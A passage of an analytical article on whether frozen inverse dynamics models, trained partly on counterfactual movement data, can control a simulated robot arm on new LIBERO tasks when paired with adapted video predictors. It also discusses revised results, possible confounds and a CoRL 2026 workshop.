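| Local-context IDM | Counterfactual only | 80 → 92 | 92 → 96 | 90 → 96 | 76 → 90 | 84.5 → 93.5 | 90.6 → 93.8 |
| Local-context IDM | Mixture | 74 → 88 | 86 → 98 | 88 → 96 | 88 → 94 | 84.0 → 94.0 | 94.4 → 95.4 |
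| Complete VTA policy | New task's demonstrations | 94 | 86 | 92 | 100 | 93.0 | – |
| Complete VTA policy | LIBERO-Long demonstrations | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.5 | 97.8 |

In the November results, the local-context IDM trained on the mixture succeeded in 188 of 200 trials on the new tasks, and the VTA policies trained on those tasks succeeded in 186 of 200. The frozen IDM therefore did about as well as action stages trained for each task, although with this many trials the true success rates could differ by about five percentage points either way.

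More surprisingly, the IDM trained only on counterfactual data, with no ordinary demonstrations, succeeded in 187 of 200 trials. In these tasks, a good video predictor can apparently supply all the guidance the robot needs, as long as the IDM can reproduce the movements in the video.

Counterfactual data and local context work well only together. With demonstrations alone, the local-context and full-context IDMs both average 44.5%. Adding counterfactual data raises the local-context average by 49.5 points but the full-context average by only 2.5.

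### What the revision changed

The biggest change is on the source tasks, which the IDM had trained on. In October, the local-context IDM trained on demonstrations succeeded in only 129 of 500 LIBERO-Long trials. In November, it succeeded in 463. The November result shows that an IDM without the instruction or history can control the robot on familiar tasks even if it has no counterfactual data, which the October result had suggested it needed.

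In the new LIBERO-Long results, the local-context IDM trained on the mixture comes within 2.4 points of the full-context IDM trained on demonstrations. Earlier images and actions, which LingBot-VA argues an inverse model needs, evidently matter little on these ten tasks. They may matter more for a robot that, unlike this one, can't measure the position of its fingers.

After the revision, the local-context IDM trained on demonstrations still failed with the frying pan. It succeeded in four of 100 trials across Tasks 21 and 45, compared with 95 for the one trained on the mixture. This comparison is more informative about transfer than October's because the November model controls the robot well on familiar tasks. The October model failed three-quarters of the time on those tasks, so it would probably have failed on new ones too.

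But the benefit of counterfactual data now looks narrower. It raises the local-context IDM's success by only eight points on each of Tasks 64 and 74, which chance could explain. More than 90% of the average gain comes from the two pan tasks, so the strongest evidence that counterfactual data helps an IDM transfer to new tasks comes from a single object in two kitchens.

On the project page, Yu and colleagues present the November figures as updates to the October tables but don't explain the change. All 15 scores for local-context IDMs rose, while every score for the full-context IDMs and complete policies stayed the same. This suggests that the team changed the local-context models or how it ran them. If it had changed the video predictors or the simulator and repeated all the tests, at least some of the other scores should have changed too.

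The local-context models may originally have received slightly different inputs in use than in training. A model trained on varied movements might be less affected by this mismatch than one trained only on smooth demonstrations, which would explain why the demonstration-only model improved most. Alternatively, the team may have retrained the models. If so, the October figures for the IDMs' accuracy on counterfactual movements, which are still on the project page, may describe older versions.

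### Why the gripper misses the pan

All three local-context IDMs turned on the stove in every trial of Tasks 21 and 45. The demonstration-only model failed afterwards, when it had to move the pan. Either the predicted video was wrong, or the model couldn't turn a good video into the right movement.

Yu and colleagues separated these causes by replacing the predicted video with video rendered by the simulator, which shows a physically possible movement without any generation errors. They executed each IDM's commands from the same simulator state and measured how far the gripper strayed from a reference movement. These are the deviations in centimetres:

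| Training data | New tasks, predicted video | New tasks, rendered video | Near the pan, predicted video | Near the pan, rendered video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.756 | 0.843 | 0.983 | 1.008 |
| Counterfactual only | 0.603 | 0.472 | 0.511 | 0.460 |
| Mixture | 0.505 | 0.368 | 0.491 | 0.404 |

Rendered video made both models with counterfactual training more accurate, but didn't help the demonstration-only model. Near the pan, that model strayed about a centimetre with either kind of video, more than twice as far as the others did with rendered video. Yu and colleagues think it follows the video but turns it into movement less precisely than the others do, and conclude that flaws in the generated video don't explain its failure.

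This fits the model's training data. An IDM has to learn which commands correspond to small differences between frames. The counterfactual data contains many examples outside the usual paths, while the demonstrations contain few.

An extra half-centimetre of error could make the fingers miss a thin handle, but that's a small difference to explain the gap between four successes and 95. The average could hide a few much larger errors at the moment of the grasp. The gripper's timing may also be wrong, which this measurement wouldn't show because it covers only position. The models trained on LIBERO-Long-CF, which has many altered gripper movements, should handle timing better. Measuring when each IDM closes the gripper, and whether the fingers are around the handle at that moment, would test this.

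### The shortcut explanation

The full-context IDM trained on the mixture had the same counterfactual data as the local-context one and more information about the task, but it averaged only 47%. Yu and colleagues suggest that it learned a shortcut. In the source tasks, a model can often predict the next action from the instruction and the history, without using the future video much. That works on LIBERO-Long but ties the model to its training tasks. A local-context IDM can't take this shortcut, and if its training data is varied enough, it has to rely on the supplied video.

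The full-context models must use the video to some extent, however. On LIBERO-Long, the full-context IDM trained on demonstrations is the action stage of the original VTA policy. That policy never put the book in the left compartment, but when its action stage received video from the adapted predictor, the success rate rose to 90%. The instruction was the same in both cases, so the improvement must have come from the video.

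The shortcut also cannot explain why the models trained only on demonstrations failed. The local-context version receives no instruction or history, but in November it scored almost the same as the full-context version. Both did well with the bowls and the book and scored close to zero with the pan. A simpler explanation is that both can follow a video when it shows the kinds of movement they trained on, and the pan requires a kind of grasp they did not train on.

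The shortcut is more useful for explaining why counterfactual data helps local-context IDMs so much more than full-context ones. A full-context model can often use the history to distinguish counterfactual segments from demonstrations, because the altered movements look jerky or begin abruptly. It could learn to rely on the video after an odd history and on the instruction after a smooth one. In a new task the history usually looks smooth, so the model would rely on the instruction. A local-context model has much less evidence to distinguish the two cases, so it would have to use the video in both.

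This account is plausible but untested. Yu and colleagues removed the instruction and the history together, so their results don't show which one causes the problem. Training one IDM with only the instruction added and another with only the history added would separate their effects. A more direct test would give a full-context IDM a video that conflicts with its instruction, such as a gripper reaching for a mug when the instruction mentions a book. If the robot moved towards the book, the model would be using the shortcut.

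Some results don't fit neatly into any of these explanations. Adding counterfactual data to the full-context IDM lowered its success with the bowls from 88% to 54%, but raised its success with the pan in the new kitchen from 0% to 38%. Both changes are too large to be chance variation between trials. The team reports one score per model and no spread across separately trained copies, so the changes could reflect variation between training runs.

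### How new the tasks are

Liu and colleagues split LIBERO-100 into LIBERO-90 and LIBERO-Long by task length. They didn't try to prevent the same scenes, objects or skills from appearing in both suites. They wanted tasks that share visual concepts and interactions.

The way they created the tasks also leads to overlap. They took common phrases, such as "Open ...", from descriptions of everyday activities in Ego4D, a large video dataset. They filled in the blanks with objects available in the simulator, then chose a scene that suited the instruction. Many tasks therefore combine the same few elements in different ways.

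Two LIBERO-Long tasks are particularly close to the new ones. In one, the robot turns on a stove and puts a moka pot on it, and in the other, it puts a book in the back compartment of a caddy. The frozen IDMs had therefore trained on turning the knob and carrying the book, which helps explain why even the models trained only on demonstrations did both well.

Task 21 may be less new than it looks. Yu and colleagues list a change of scene only for Task 45, so Task 21 presumably takes place in a kitchen from the source tasks. If the frying pan was already there in the source recordings, some of the random movements in LIBERO-Long-CF may have pushed or gripped it. Two of the three local-context IDMs would then have practiced with this pan, while the third would not. Counting the segments in which the gripper touches the pan would show whether this happened. It would also show whether counterfactual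 data teaches an IDM to handle new objects in general or only those within reach.

The video predictors may also have had an advantage, because the OpenWAM model card lists LIBERO among the sources for video pretraining. That wouldn't explain the differences between the IDMs on a given task, since they all used the same predictor, but it could raise all their scores by making the predicted videos better than they would be for a completely unfamiliar task.

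### Action labels and real robots

The biggest limit on the result is that the team trained the new video predictors with robot actions as well as video. They took each predictor from a VTA policy trained on the new task's demonstrations, where errors in the actions could also change the video network's weights. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a robot can learn a new task from video alone. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the experiment as a test of whether an action model can be reused after the video predictor has adapted.

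The frozen IDM currently offers little practical advantage on these tasks. Anyone who has demonstrations with recorded actions can train the complete VTA policy, which works about as well and doesn't need a second large model. The IDM's main appeal would be learning from videos without recorded actions, such as one of a person putting a pan on a stove.

A fairly simple next experiment is to adapt each predictor using the same demonstrations with the actions removed, then connect it to the same frozen IDM. There is some reason to expect this to work, since one design in Wang et al.'s OpenWAM study did better when errors in the actions couldn't change the video network. If success stayed near 94%, the case for separate IDMs would be much stronger. Videos of people would be a harder test, because the predictor would also have to turn hand motion into gripper motion.

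All the tasks also use the same simulated arm, controller and physics. That's reasonable if the goal is to reuse an IDM on one robot, since a real robot's arm doesn't change between tasks. But the experiment doesn't show whether the IDM would work with a different arm, or with a pan much heavier than anything in its training data.

With only 50 trials per task, the large differences are reliable but the small ones aren't. On Task 21, a score of 96% is consistent with a true success rate of about 87% to 99%, and a score of 6% with a rate of about 2% to 16%. But the data can't show whether it's better to train a local-context IDM on the mixture or on counterfactual data alone.

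The team hasn't tried swapping predictors on a real robot. Yu and colleagues write that doing so will require a more efficient way to collect physical data. Without a simulator to restore the starting state, someone would have to put the objects back after each bad movement.

The IDM may not need exact restarts, however, because its training loss never compares movements from the same starting point. Ordinary recordings of a robot pushing, gripping and dropping things might work nearly as well. Yu and colleagues say their method can use failed or exploratory movements from a physical robot, but they haven't yet collected any for this purpose.

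### The workshop in Austin

The November figures come from a paper for a workshop at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL), "Do Robots Need World Models?: A Debate on Dynamics Learning, Planning ..." (CoRL list of workshops, 2026). End-to-end learning means training one policy to map observations directly to actions, as a VLA does. CoRL scheduled all the workshops as half-day events in Austin, Texas, on 9 November, and asked organisers to favour working discussions over back-to-back talks (CoRL, *Call for Workshops*, 2026).

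The project page reports a best position paper award. Position papers argue for a view about where a field should go, so the award is better evidence that the organisers valued the argument than that anyone checked the revised numbers.

animajumdar (2026), in *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, sets out the usual case for world models, which is that they let a robot plan. It can generate a video of success and use an IDM to find the actions, or predict the results of different actions and choose the best plan. The frozen-IDM experiment is a direct test of the first approach, and its results are encouraging.

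OpenWAM also provides evidence that a policy can do well without generated video, since its Decoupled program does well on LIBERO without using the predicted video. The frozen-IDM results suggest that generated video is more useful when the task changes, because it lets someone replace the part that decides what should happen and keep the part that moves the arm.

The strongest challenge to specialised robot models that week came from a general-purpose model released outside the workshop. *Robots Still Suck*, ChinaTalk's report from the conference, notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the same day as the workshops. At its highest effort setting, it succeeded in 64.9% of trials on RoboDojo, a benchmark for controlling two robotic arms. The best system in Wang et al.'s comparison scored 19.3%. The test conditions may have differed, but a gap of more than 45 points still suggests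 that a robot may be able to get much of the physical understanding it needs from a large general-purpose model, without a separate video predictor. Such a model would still have to respond fast enough to control a moving arm.
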